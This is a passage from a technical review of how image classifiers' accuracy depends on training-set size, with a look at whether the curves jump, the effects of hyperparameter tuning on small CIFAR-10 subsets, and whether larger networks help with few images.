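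Even where a threshold exists, a practical algorithm may need more data than that. In one task, 1.249 examples per weight are enough to determine the answer, but the best efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed reaches zero error only above about 1.493. Ordinary logistic regression did not reach zero error near 1.493. In another of their tasks, the label depends on whether the total is far from zero or close to it. The best possible error there is no better than guessing until there is one example per weight, and then drops to zero. The efficient algorithm needs 1.566 examples per weight, and a neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, and with considerably more data. The position of a jump in a measured curve therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

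### Tasks made of parts within parts

Random inputs have no structure, whereas a photograph of a dog contains a head and a body, the head contains ears and eyes, and these contain edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built an artificial task with this kind of structure, the random hierarchy model. Each class label can produce any of m different groups of high-level features, each of those features can produce any of m groups of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The result is a string of symbols rather than a picture. The m groups that come from the same feature are synonyms, because swapping one for another leaves the label unchanged.

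Deep networks stayed near chance on this task until the training set reached a certain size, and then their error fell along an S-shaped curve. Cagnetta and colleagues defined the critical size as the number of examples at which error drops below a tenth of the error from guessing. With n_c classes, it closely followed

n* = n_c·m^L

The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. A learner can discover that two groups of symbols are synonyms by counting how often each appears in each class, since synonyms appear equally often. The signal is the real difference in frequency between groups that are not synonyms, and the noise is the error in the counts from a finite training set.

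Suppose there are n_c = 10 classes, L = 3 levels, m = 10 synonyms and 20 features per level. The lowest level then has 200 possible groups. Each class can reach that level by 10³ = 1,000 routes, so a given group appears in about 5 of them. If the routes are independent, the frequencies differ between groups by about 1/√5, or 45%, which is the signal. A training set of n examples contains about n/2,000 examples from a given class with a given group in a given position. The sampling noise in this count is 141% with 1,000 examples, 45% with 10,000 and 14% with 100,000. Signal and noise are equal at 10,000 examples, which is n_c·m^L.

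Other experiments support this explanation. Networks with one hidden layer needed to train on a fixed share of all possible strings, so the number of examples they needed grew exponentially with string length. Deep networks had the same limitation when their features barely changed during training. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the link between low-level groups and classes, the accuracy of deep networks stayed close to chance in most cases, even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples.

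The critical size marks the middle of a steep curve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's internal features were to swapping synonyms. When they divided n by the critical size, the curves for tasks of different sizes coincided. The fall in sensitivity therefore seems to have about the same width on a logarithmic axis however large the task is, whereas the perceptron's jump becomes sharper as N grows.

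For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a critical size between about 1,000 and 30,000 images if m is between 5 and 15 and there are three levels (L = 3). The steep region of the ResNet-18 curve, 500 to 10,000 images, overlaps with this range. The overlap is encouraging but weak evidence for the formula, because m and L are plausible guesses and the range covers a factor of almost 30. With m = 10, using four levels instead of three would raise the estimate to 100,000, twice the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

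### Delayed generalisation and critical dataset size

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly long before its accuracy on new ones rises. Most reported cases come from small tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic. The jump in accuracy happens as training continues on a fixed set of examples, but a larger set can shorten the delay, and below some critical size the network does not generalise at all.

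Some researchers explain sudden changes in accuracy as a competition between two solutions, one that memorises the examples and one that follows the rule. If memorising needs larger weights with every added example, while the rule needs the same size of weights however many examples there are, then memorising needs smaller weights than the rule only for small training sets. A network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, would then switch from memorising to the rule at the training set size where both need equally large weights. Accuracy can therefore change suddenly even if the size of the weights each solution needs changes smoothly with the number of examples.

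*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tested part of this idea by training small transformers to fill in a 6×6 table of scores that compares two short strings of letters. Each table came with four random bits, which the network could only memorise. Memorising the bits took longer as the training set grew, and with many examples the network learned the rule-based table before it memorised the bits. This supports the idea that memorising becomes harder with more data, though So and colleagues measured training steps, not the size of the weights.

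They define the critical size as the smallest tested training set with which at least one run reaches a chosen accuracy within 50,000 training steps, so it depends on the chosen accuracy, the number of steps and the sizes tested. They tested 10,000 and 50,000 images but nothing in between, so a critical size reported as 50,000 could lie anywhere in that gap.

The scoring can make such a threshold look sharper than it is. So and colleagues counted a table as correct only if every entry was right. The first row and column are always the same, which leaves 25 entries to work out. If errors in these entries were independent, 90% accuracy per entry would give 7% correct tables, 95% would give 28% and 99% would give 78%. Steady improvement in accuracy per entry would then look like a sudden jump in the share of correct tables. Similarly, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* attributes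 some sudden abilities in large language models mostly to pass/fail scoring, because the jump disappears with a continuous measure. Accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is less vulnerable to this effect, since each image needs only one correct answer and the score averages over 10,000 images.

Researchers have also produced grokking on MNIST by training on about 1,000 images from unusually large starting weights. This does not suggest a threshold at 1,000 images, because the large weights delay learning that would otherwise happen quickly. Nielsen's convolutional network scored 86.5% with only 100 images, so 1,000 are plenty for good accuracy with ordinary starting weights. However, if training on a small subset stops during such a delay, the low accuracy can look like the result of having too few images.

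### How many thresholds add up to a smooth curve

Recognising photographs probably involves many separate skills, such as telling cats from dogs in profile or recognising a ship in fog. Each could have its own sharp threshold without the overall accuracy ever jumping. Suppose ten skills are each worth nine points of accuracy, and the first appears at 100 images, the next at 200, the next at 400 and so on. Accuracy would then rise by a steady nine points with each doubling of the training set. CNN-hc's even gains on CIFAR-10 look like this, but they also fit a smooth formula, so the curve alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

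Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, worked this out for the hierarchical task. In the original version, all the rules that turn a feature into lower-level symbols are equally common, so the network learns them all at about the same n. In the new version, some rules are common and others rare. The k-th most common rule has frequency f_k, proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and the network learns it when n exceeds

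n_k = v·m^(L−1) / f_k

where v is the number of features at each level. An input is classified correctly only if the network has learned the rules behind all its groups of symbols.

In one of their experiments, v and m are both 25, there are two levels and each input contains two groups. The table shows their formula applied to this case, with a = 1. Guessing among the 25 classes gives an error of 96%.

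| Training examples (per class) | Error if rules are equally common, % | Rules learned if some are rarer | Error if some are rarer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (20) | 96 | 0 of 25 | 96 |
| 2,000 (80) | 96 | 1 | 61 |
| 5,000 (200) | 96 | 2 | 39 |
| 10,000 (400) | 96 | 3 | 28 |
| 20,000 (800) | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| 50,000 (2,000) | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| 200,000 (8,000) | 0 | 14 | 4 |

When all the rules are equally common, the error collapses at 15,625 examples. When some are rarer than others, the thresholds range from about 1,000 examples for the most common rule to about 630,000 for the rarest, and the error declines gradually. The most common rules still cause visible steps, the largest at about 1,000 examples, but the later steps are too small to see. If there were infinitely many increasingly rare rules, the error would follow a power law with exponent a/(1 + a), which is 0.5 here. In experiments,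 the errors of three-layer convolutional networks closely matched the predicted curves.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* proves the same exponent for its simpler model, in which a learner masters each situation the first time it appears. The proof sums the probability that each situation has not yet appeared, weighted by how often that situation occurs, and replaces the sum with an integral. The model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is most of what an image classifier does. The review also shows that a power law can arise from variation among learners or from the way training converges, so the cause of a curve can't be inferred from its shape.

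The number of examples needed to master a skill affects how sharp the fall is. If one example is enough and all skills are equally common, n must grow 22-fold for the share of mastered skills to rise from 10% to 90%. If there are instead 20 equally common skills that each need 50 examples, a skill reaches its 50th example at about 1,000 images, give or take 140, so the share rises from 10% to 90% between roughly 820 and 1,180 images. A visibly sharp fall is therefore most likely when the skills are about equally common and each needs many examples.

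### Whether the image benchmarks show jumps

Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 does not stay at chance level and then suddenly improve. Networks already score above chance with one image per class, so any point at which learning begins would have to lie below 10 images in total. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues did find a stretch at chance level, but the error then fell as a power law instead of dropping suddenly, as it would on a smooth curve that flattens near chance.

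The small variation between runs is also evidence against a jump on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-34's largest gain was 8.5 points, between 320 and 640 images. If this gain came from a jump that only half of the runs had made by 640 images, the standard deviation between runs at that size would be more than four points, but Arora and colleagues measured 1.1. This does not rule out a jump between the two sizes that all the runs had made by 640 images.

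The ResNet-20's steep region on CIFAR-10 moves to larger training sets when the network is trained without augmentation, and CNN-hc has no such region. This rules out a threshold that belongs to the dataset alone, but a threshold could still depend on the network and how it trains, as in the perceptron.

SVHN is a stronger candidate for a true threshold, because both networks gained about 24 points or more between 100 and 200 images. A sudden jump is most likely when a network has to learn a few common skills before it can recognise any class. SVHN might fit this case if the network must first learn to ignore the background and the colour of the digits. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the published training-set sizes are too far apart to show whether the gain comes all at once.

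Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, looked for a different kind of threshold, the training set size at which a network starts to beat its own kernel, which describes how the network would behave if training left its features unchanged. On two artificial tasks, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's once the training set passed about 1,000 examples. On one of them, the network's test loss was 6.3 with 100 examples and 0.0000002 with 20,000. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet's error followed the kernel's up to about 10,000 images and showed no comparable drop.

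The training set size at which a network overtakes a kernel on CIFAR-10 also varies between studies. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, the ResNet-34 matched the kernel method at 1,280 images, far below 10,000. The two figures don't conflict, because the networks and kernels differ, but they provide no evidence of a common critical size.

### Measurements that would separate a jump from a steep slope

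The most direct test for a threshold is to measure accuracy at more training-set sizes inside the steep region. On SVHN, eight sizes, each 10% larger than the last (100, 110, 121, ...), would cover the range from 100 to 195 images. A smooth rise of 24 points per doubling would add about 3.3 points at each step, while a jump would put most of the 24 points into one step. If single runs vary by about two points, averaging 30 runs at each size would give an uncertainty of about half a point on each difference, which is small enough to tell a smooth rise from a jump.

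An average can still hide a jump, because if every run jumps at a different size between 100 and 200 images, the average rises smoothly. The experimenter should therefore draw one order of images for each run and train on the first 100, the first 110 and so on, which gives each run its own curve. Near a true jump, the scores at a single size should also form two clusters, one at low accuracy and one at high accuracy, with few runs in between. If half of the runs have made a jump of 24 points, the standard deviation would be about 12 points, compared with a few points for a smooth slope. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* found the corresponding behaviour in perceptrons, where the perfect solution and a poor one that can trap the learner coexist at intermediate sizes.

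Networks should also be trained for several lengths of time at each training-set size. If the apparent threshold moves to smaller n with longer training, part of the drop in accuracy below it comes from stopping too early. Recording the probability that the network assigns to the correct class would also help, since this probability can rise before the predicted class changes.

The hardest test to run is whether the fall in error becomes sharper as the task grows. An experimenter can increase a perceptron's number of inputs, N, but an image collection has no exact equivalent, and the closest substitute is the number of classes. The random hierarchy model predicts that the critical training set size is proportional to the number of classes. Training on five CIFAR-10 classes instead of ten should therefore halve the total number of images at which error falls steeply and leave the number per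 class unchanged. Experimenters can vary the numbers of hierarchical levels and synonyms only in artificial images generated by known rules.

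## How the training procedure changes the size of the drop

A network trained on 500 images can score badly because 500 images contain too little information, or because its training settings suit 50,000 images. Many published curves don't separate these causes, since researchers often choose the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for the full dataset and keep them for every subset.

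### Epochs and gradient steps

A common CIFAR-10 recipe trains for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. The table shows how many training steps this takes for training sets of different sizes, counting an incomplete last batch as one step.

| Training images (per class) | Steps per epoch | Steps in 200 epochs | Epochs needed for 78,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5,000) | 391 | 78,200 | 200 |
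| 5,000 (500) | 40 | 8,000 | 1,955 |
| 500 (50) | 4 | 800 | 19,550 |

Each network trains on each of its images 200 times, so the network with 500 images updates its weights about a hundredth as many times as the network with the full set. Its training may therefore end while accuracy on new images is still rising. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by giving every subset the same number of weight updates per epoch.

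When the learning-rate schedule is set in epochs, a smaller training set means fewer steps before each cut in the learning rate. *How much data do you need?* (2024), a study of CIFAR-10 subsets, describes a typical set-up for a ResNet-18, with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001, and cuts in the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. With batches of 128, the first cut comes after about 39,000 steps on the full set and after 400 steps on 500 images.

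### Why the best settings change with the training-set size

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a step removes one part in 100,000. If nothing else changed the weights and α stayed constant, 78,000 steps would shrink them by 54%, and 800 steps by less than 1%. A coefficient that has a substantial effect on the full dataset therefore has almost none in a short run on 500 images.

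Having fewer training images is also a reason to use stronger weight decay, however long the run is. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, minimise the sum of the losses on all n training images plus a fixed penalty on large weights. Most software minimises the average loss instead. Dividing the sum by n also divides the penalty by n, so the same penalty corresponds to a weight decay proportional to 1/n. A value of 0.0001 at 50,000 images becomes 0.01 at 500.

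Batch normalisation complicates this argument. It rescales each layer's outputs, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and smaller weights no longer mean a simpler function. Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) explain in *No Data Augmentation?* that gradient steps lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so stronger weight decay acts like a larger learning rate, and the two have to be tuned together. *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) found a similar link in a three-layer network on CIFAR-10. Large learning rates already reduce overfitting, so the best weight decay depends on the learning rate.

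The best batch size changes too, because the gradient from one batch differs randomly from the gradient over the whole training set. Smith and Le measure this noise, for batches of B images, as

g = α·(n/B − 1)

They argue that some noise helps by pushing the weights out of narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, but that too much noise stops the network from fitting the images. If one noise level is best, the best batch size is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of training images. The common recipe gives a noise level of g = 39 with 50,000 images and 0.29 with 500. Raising g back to 39 with 500 images and the same learning rate would require batches of about one image.

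Smith and Le tested how the best batch size depends on the number of training images, using MNIST and a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. With 1,000 images, accuracy after 10,000 steps was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the network failed to train with batches smaller than about 10. The best batch size grew with the training set, but it was proportional to the number of images only above about 20,000. This suggests that smaller batches are better with a few hundred images, but the proportional rule doesn't give a reliable size for them.

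Training length alone has little effect on the learning rate that gives the best test accuracy. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that training a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 128 times as many epochs only halved this rate, while the rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16. So if a small subset needs a very different learning rate, the shorter run is unlikely to be the only reason.

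### A benchmark with 500 CIFAR-10 images

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*, measured how much learning rate and weight decay matter. They trained WRN-16-8, a 16-layer ResNet with eight times the basic number of filters, on 500 CIFAR-10 images (50 per class) and tested it on ciFAIR-10, the CIFAR-10 test set without duplicates. Accuracy was about 46% at the usual learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, and about 58% with the best combination from a grid search. The best settings were right next to ones that made training diverge, so searching for them is risky.

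The benchmark was mainly meant to compare eight methods designed for small datasets. Some of the original papers had compared a carefully tuned new method with a plain classifier at default settings. Brigato and colleagues instead tuned every method and the plain classifier with the same search. They held back about 200 of the 500 images for validation and tried 250 combinations of settings, stopping weak runs early. Learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.1, and batches held 10, 25 or 50 images. They then retrained ten times with the chosen settings, using all 500 images for 500 epochs each time. In their 2022 version, they added two methods and repeated the search on three different subsets.

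| Method | What it changes | 2021 accuracy %, one subset | 2022 accuracy %, three subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, default settings | – | about 46 | 46.5 |
| Plain classifier, tuned | – | 58.2 | 55.2 |
| Harmonic networks | Combines fixed wave-shaped filters | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Distilling visual priors | Learns first without labels, then trains a second network to copy the first | – | 57.8 |
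| T-vMF similarity | Loss that groups each class tightly | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| OLÉ | Loss that separates the classes' features | 54.9 | 55.2 |
| Full convolution | Treats image edges differently | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| Deep hybrid networks | Fixed filters before the learned layers | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Dual selective kernels | Two-branch blocks | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Cosine loss plus cross-entropy | Loss that also compares feature directions | 51.7 | 52.8 |
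| Cosine loss | Loss that compares only feature directions | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Gradient penalty | Penalises sensitivity to the input | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| Auxiliary learning | Adds generated side tasks | – | 51.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the tuned plain classifier beat all eight specialised methods in 2021, but in 2022 three methods beat it and one tied with it. Tuning added 8.7 points in 2022, and the best specialised method added another 2.8. The 2022 version also covers birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval manuscripts. Across all five datasets, tuning raised the plain classifier's average from 57.7% to 70.2%, and only harmonic networks did clearly better, at 74.0%.

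Weak baselines made the specialised methods look better than they were. The original paper on deep hybrid networks reported 54.7% accuracy against 46.5% for a plain classifier, a lead of 8.2 points. When both were tuned, the hybrid networks trailed the classifier by 1.3 points. The lead of harmonic networks shrank from 6.2 points to 2.8.

The plain classifier's accuracy fell by three points between the two versions, mostly because the second used several subsets and a separate search for each. Most of the gaps between methods are no larger than that, so the rankings are uncertain. The cosine loss has identical figures in both versions on every dataset they share, so Brigato and colleagues probably reused those runs.

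For one of the three CIFAR-10 subsets, the search chose batches of 10, a learning rate of 0.0046 and a weight decay of 0.0053. The weight decay is 53 times the default, within a factor of two of the 1/n rule's prediction. With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 45% over the 25,000 steps of a run, close to the 54% for the full dataset. The noise formula fits less well, giving 0.22 for the tuned settings and 39 for the full dataset, although the strong weight decay makes each step larger in effect than the learning rate alone would indicate.

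### Choosing settings with 200 validation images

Training on a small subset requires careful tuning, but the subset provides few images to tune with. Brigato and Mougiakakou trained WRN-16-1, the narrowest network of the same family, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The combination with the best validation accuracy (52.5%) scored 53.3% on the test set. Another combination scored 59.8% on the test set but only 45.0% on the validation set, so choosing by validation accuracy missed it.

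The 7.5-point gap in validation accuracy is 15 images out of 200. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is ±7 points with 200 validation images and ±1.4 points with 5,000. Picking the highest of 100 noisy scores tends to favor settings that did well by chance. The search also trains on 300 images to choose settings for training on 500. Brigato and colleagues saw a similar gap with the cosine loss function, where settings chosen on validation images gave accuracy about 5 points lower than the best settings in a grid scored on the test set.

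Brigato and Mougiakakou chose settings without any validation images, so the network could train on all 500 images from the start. They discarded every network that failed to reach 100% accuracy on its training images, then chose the one whose weight vector was shortest after the first epoch, or 50 steps. Across six set-ups, the rank correlation between this length and the test loss ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. The rule raised the test accuracy of WRN-16-1 from 53.3% to 56.9%.

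Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024), in *Twin*, turned this into a more general procedure. If any network exceeds 99% training accuracy, Twin picks the one with the shortest weight vector at the end of training. If none does, it picks the lowest training loss. The reasoning comes from a formula that they fitted to the training loss and test loss of many networks:

L_test = P·L_train^β + Q·L_train^(−v) + E

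The first term shrinks as the network fits its images better. The second grows as the training loss approaches zero, which happens when the weights keep growing after the network fits every image. From that point, a lower training loss is misleading, and the length of the weight vector is a better guide. They present the formula as an assumption based on their runs.

Across 37 combinations of dataset and network, the settings Twin chose came within an average of 1.28 points of the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with a small fully connected network, Twin reached 89.2%, compared with 89.4% for the best setting in the grid.

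### Seven stages from 53.3% to 66.5%

In a 2023 study, Brigato and Mougiakakou added changes one at a time on the 500-image benchmark, using batches of 10 and only shifts and mirroring as augmentation.

| Stage | Test accuracy % | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1, settings chosen on validation images | 53.3 | – |
| Settings chosen by weight length | 56.9 | 3.6 |
| No momentum | 58.1 | 1.2 |
| Network 3 times as wide | 62.8 | 4.7 |
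| Network 10 times as wide | 65.2 | 2.4 |
| 75,000 steps instead of 25,000 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Network 22 times as wide | 66.5 | 0.6 |

The three changes to the training procedure add 5.5 points and the three increases in width add 7.7, but this split depends on the order in which the changes are made. Tripling the number of steps raised the best accuracy by 4 points for the narrowest network, but by only 1.5 to 2.1 points for the wider ones. Training the narrowest network even longer, for up to 4,500 epochs, brought no significant further gain.

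The benefit of width also depends on tuning. The widest network beat the narrowest by about 3 points when weight decay was fixed at 0.00005 and only the learning rate was tuned, and by 7 points when both were tuned.

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. In comparisons at three widths, networks without momentum had the lower test loss in 51%, 49% and 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. The 1.2 points gained by removing momentum may come from the selection rule, which ranks networks somewhat differently without it. The final 66.5% comes from a single dataset, and the same test images were used to choose each change.

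### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Hoiem and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the basic rule) with momentum; SGD without momentum; Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight; and Ranger, which combines a version of Adam with two other refinements. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet, all four gave similar learning curves. When it was trained from scratch, Ranger had the lowest error with the full training set, and its error rose least as the set shrank. SGD without momentum did worst, and its results varied most between subsets. They conclude that the optimiser matters most with little data, no pretraining, or both.

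The poor result for SGD without momentum conflicts with Brigato and Mougiakakou's finding that momentum made no consistent difference, possibly because they tuned weight decay, while Hoiem and colleagues kept it at 0.0001 and searched only for a learning rate. Hoiem and colleagues also chose Ranger partly because early experiments showed that it was less sensitive to its settings. Some of the difference between optimisers may therefore come from tuning, because a less sensitive optimiser has an advantage when researchers leave some settings untuned.

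Hoiem and colleagues suspect that the exponent γ of a learning curve depends mainly on optimisation and training settings, and they treat a value far from 0.5 as a possible sign of poor tuning. If they are right, some of the differences between published exponents come from differences in training settings. The loss function can also change the slope, as the GenCE loss did in tests by Zhan and colleagues.

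### What tuning recovers

Reinders, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2025) report a learning curve for the tuned plain classifier in *HydraMix*, where it is the baseline for a new augmentation method. They trained WRN-16-8 on balanced CIFAR-10 subsets with the settings from the 2021 benchmark, tested it on ciFAIR-10, and averaged five runs. The last column, interpolated from the DeepCore curve, shows how many images DeepCore's ResNet-18 needs to reach the same accuracy under the 200-epoch recipe.

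| Training images (per class) | Tuned WRN-16-8, accuracy % | Gain per doubling | Images DeepCore's ResNet-18 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5) | 31.4 | – | about 270 |
| 100 (10) | 38.1 | 6.7 | about 540 |
| 200 (20) | 47.5 | 9.4 | about 930 |
| 300 (30) | 53.2 | 9.7 | about 1,300 |
| 500 (50) | 58.8 | 7.7 | about 1,800 |
| 1,000 (100) | 70.3 | 11.5 | about 3,600 |

With 500 images, the tuned network scores 22 points more than DeepCore's ResNet-18. Part of that gap comes from the different network, and ciFAIR-10 is slightly harder than the test set DeepCore used. The tuned network still gains 11.5 points between 500 and 1,000 images, about the same as DeepCore's network gains per doubling between 500 and 10,000. The better recipe and network therefore move the steep part of the curve to training sets about 4 to 5 times smaller, without flattening it. The true shift may be larger, because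 Reinders and colleagues used settings tuned at 500 images for all six sizes.

These estimates assume that a wide ResNet reaches about 95% accuracy with all 50,000 images, like the other networks in this report. Based on the 2022 benchmark's averages, cutting the training set to 500 images lowers WRN-16-8's accuracy by about 49 points with the default settings and about 40 with tuned ones. A wider network and longer training reduce the drop to about 28 points. Tuning on the full set as well would probably make these drops only slightly larger, since the default settings came from large datasets. The best WRN-16-22 in Brigato and Mougiakakou's search, which they could identify only by looking at the test labels, scored 67.6%, so even a perfect choice among their settings would leave a drop of about 27 points.

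## Whether large or small networks do better with few images

Brigato and Mougiakakou improved accuracy with 500 CIFAR-10 training images by widening a network that already had far more weights than images. Classical statistics predicts that widening such a network would lower its accuracy, and small networks do better in some experiments on small subsets. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training settings and in what each study counts as a large network.

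### The classical argument for small models

Test error comes partly from bias, which arises when a model is too simple to represent the right answer, and partly from variance, which arises when a model fits accidents of its training examples. Extra capacity lowers bias and raises variance, so test error plotted against capacity should form a U. Removing training images raises variance most for the largest models, so the lowest test error should then occur at a smaller model size.

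Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model has d weights, there are n examples (more than d), and the answers contain random noise with variance σ². Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives the resulting increase in squared error as approximately

σ²·d / (n − d)

With 10,000 examples, the error from estimating the weights is 1% of the noise variance for a model with 100 weights and 0.1% for one with 10, so almost any useful extra input is worth including. With 200 examples, it is 100% and 5%, so the 90 extra weights are worth including only if they remove a lot of bias.

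The formula applies only when there are more examples than weights, which is seldom true in subset experiments, so the classical argument is much less reliable for them.

### Width and training-set size together

Bornschein and colleagues tested the argument by varying the width of a network and the number of training images at the same time.

| Network | Images | Widths tested | Training-set sizes |
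|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 4 to 4,096 units | 50 to 50,000 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 4 to 4,096 units | 2,800 to 50,000 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2 to 256 channels | 2,800 to 50,000 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 16 to 1,024 channels | 2,300 to 1.28 million |

Training on each subset used as many gradient steps as training on the full dataset, and no run was stopped early. The learning rate for each network and training-set size was chosen on held-out images from the subset.

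Wider networks generally did better at every training-set size, with diminishing gains from each increase in width. The width needed for a near-best result was also about the same at every size. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network needed 1,024 to 2,048 units per layer with either 2,800 or 50,000 images. On ImageNet, the ResNet-101 needed about 384 channels in its first block with either 10,000 or 1.2 million images. Even with 2,300 ImageNet images (2.3 per class), a ResNet-101 with four times the standard number of channels, and 16 times the weights, did no worse than the standard one. Under the classical argument, the best width should have shrunk with the data.

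The CIFAR-10 width experiments begin at 2,800 images, so they do not cover the smallest subsets. The MNIST ones go down to 50.

These comparisons use cross-entropy after temperature calibration, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes how confident the network is but not which class it chooses. Suppose a two-class network is right on 80% of images, and its scores for the two classes always differ by 10. Its average cross-entropy is about 2.0, almost all of it from the confident mistakes. A temperature of 5 lowers the average to about 0.5, and accuracy stays at 80%. Calibration therefore separates the effect of overconfidence from the effect of wrong answers. Bornschein and colleagues regularly saw a small rise in error at about the point where a network had nearly fitted its training images. They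 could usually reduce it by making the network larger and tuning the learning rate more carefully.

More recent work also finds that extra width does no harm or helps. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST until they made almost no training errors. The gap between test error and training error was 2.05 percentage points at a width of 64, 1.87 at 128 and 2.15 at 1,024, even though the widest network had more than twice as many weights as the narrowest.

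*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) trained networks with binary weights either by gradient descent or by randomly sampling weights that fit the training data. Accuracy rose consistently with width, while extra depth had mixed effects. In most cases the advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew. An earlier study found that width helped gradient descent but not random guessing of weights, so whether width helps without gradient descent may depend on the networks and data.

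### The ranking hypothesis

Bornschein and colleagues also compared different architectures and never found two learning curves that clearly crossed. They therefore proposed that if architecture A beats architecture B on average at one training-set size, it beats B at every size, provided the images come from the same source. The hypothesis applies only if the optimiser is well tuned and both networks are far beyond the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit all its training images. In practice, they counted a network as large enough if doubling its weights brought no noticeable gain.

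On MNIST they compared fully connected networks, with and without dropout, against a convolutional network with four layers of 256 channels. On CIFAR-10 they compared a similar convolutional network with a fully connected one, a ResNet-20 and a wide ResNet, using subsets from 50 images up to the full training set. They also tested five architectures from a public collection, chosen to span its range of quality, to check whether the pattern held only for well-designed networks. On ImageNet they averaged five runs per point instead of 30.

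The differences between architectures were often larger at intermediate training-set sizes than on the full dataset. With very few images every network performs near chance, and with very many they should all approach the same minimum error. A subset can therefore be better than the full set for choosing an architecture, and training on it can take less compute. ResNets trained on 128,000 ImageNet images finished in a quarter to a seventh of the gradient steps that the full set required.

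Bornschein and colleagues acknowledge that no theory supports the hypothesis. The evidence is also weaker on CIFAR-10 than elsewhere, because the networks performed similarly and results varied more between runs. Two curves could cross unnoticed within that variation.

### Depth and width after pretraining

Hoiem and colleagues fitted power laws to the learning curves of networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100. The table gives the test error from those fits at the largest and smallest training-set sizes. All but the last two rows are for networks first trained on ImageNet. "Wide" means twice the usual width, and the ensemble averages the predictions of six separate networks.

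| Network | Weights, millions | Error % at 40,000 images (400 per class) | Error % at 2,500 images (25 per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 18.3 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.9 | 14.0 | 34.4 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 126.9 | 13.4 | 30.8 |
| Six ResNet-18s | 70.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 11.7 | 27.9 | 75.0 |
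| ResNet-50, from scratch | 25.6 | 27.7 | 76.7 |

Among the pretrained networks, depth helps more when there are fewer images. ResNet-101 beats ResNet-18 by about 4 points at 40,000 images and by about 10 at 2,500. This surprised Hoiem and colleagues, who were testing the popular belief that deep networks do worse on small training sets. One large network also did better than an ensemble of small ones with a similar total number of weights.

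However, a larger pretrained network may have learned more from ImageNet. The two networks trained from scratch are a fairer test of capacity, and they are about equally accurate. The ResNet-50 is 0.2 points better at 40,000 images and 1.7 points worse at 2,500, the smallest size, where the difference is within the error of the fits.

### Small convolutional networks against a ResNet

The best-known evidence for small networks comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments that Brigato and Iocchi ran without data augmentation. In the table, CNN-lc is the narrowest of their three plain networks and CNN-hc is the widest. Both use dropout.

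| Training images (per class) | CNN-lc (27,000 weights) | CNN-hc (398,000 weights) | ResNet-20 (273,000 weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10) | 29.7 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| 200 (20) | 34.9 | 37.0 | 29.0 |
| 400 (40) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 31.9 |
| 800 (80) | 44.9 | 48.1 | 38.5 |
| 1,600 (160) | 49.4 | 53.9 | 44.7 |
| 3,200 (320) | 53.9 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| 6,400 (640) | 58.1 | 64.8 | 62.3 |
| 12,800 (1,280) | 62.3 | 69.8 | 71.5 |

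With up to 3,200 training images, even the narrowest plain network is more accurate than the ResNet-20, though it has only a tenth as many weights. CNN-hc stays ahead until between 6,400 and 12,800 images. The ResNet-20 catches up sooner on easier datasets, at about 800 images on SVHN and between 3,200 and 6,400 on Fashion-MNIST.

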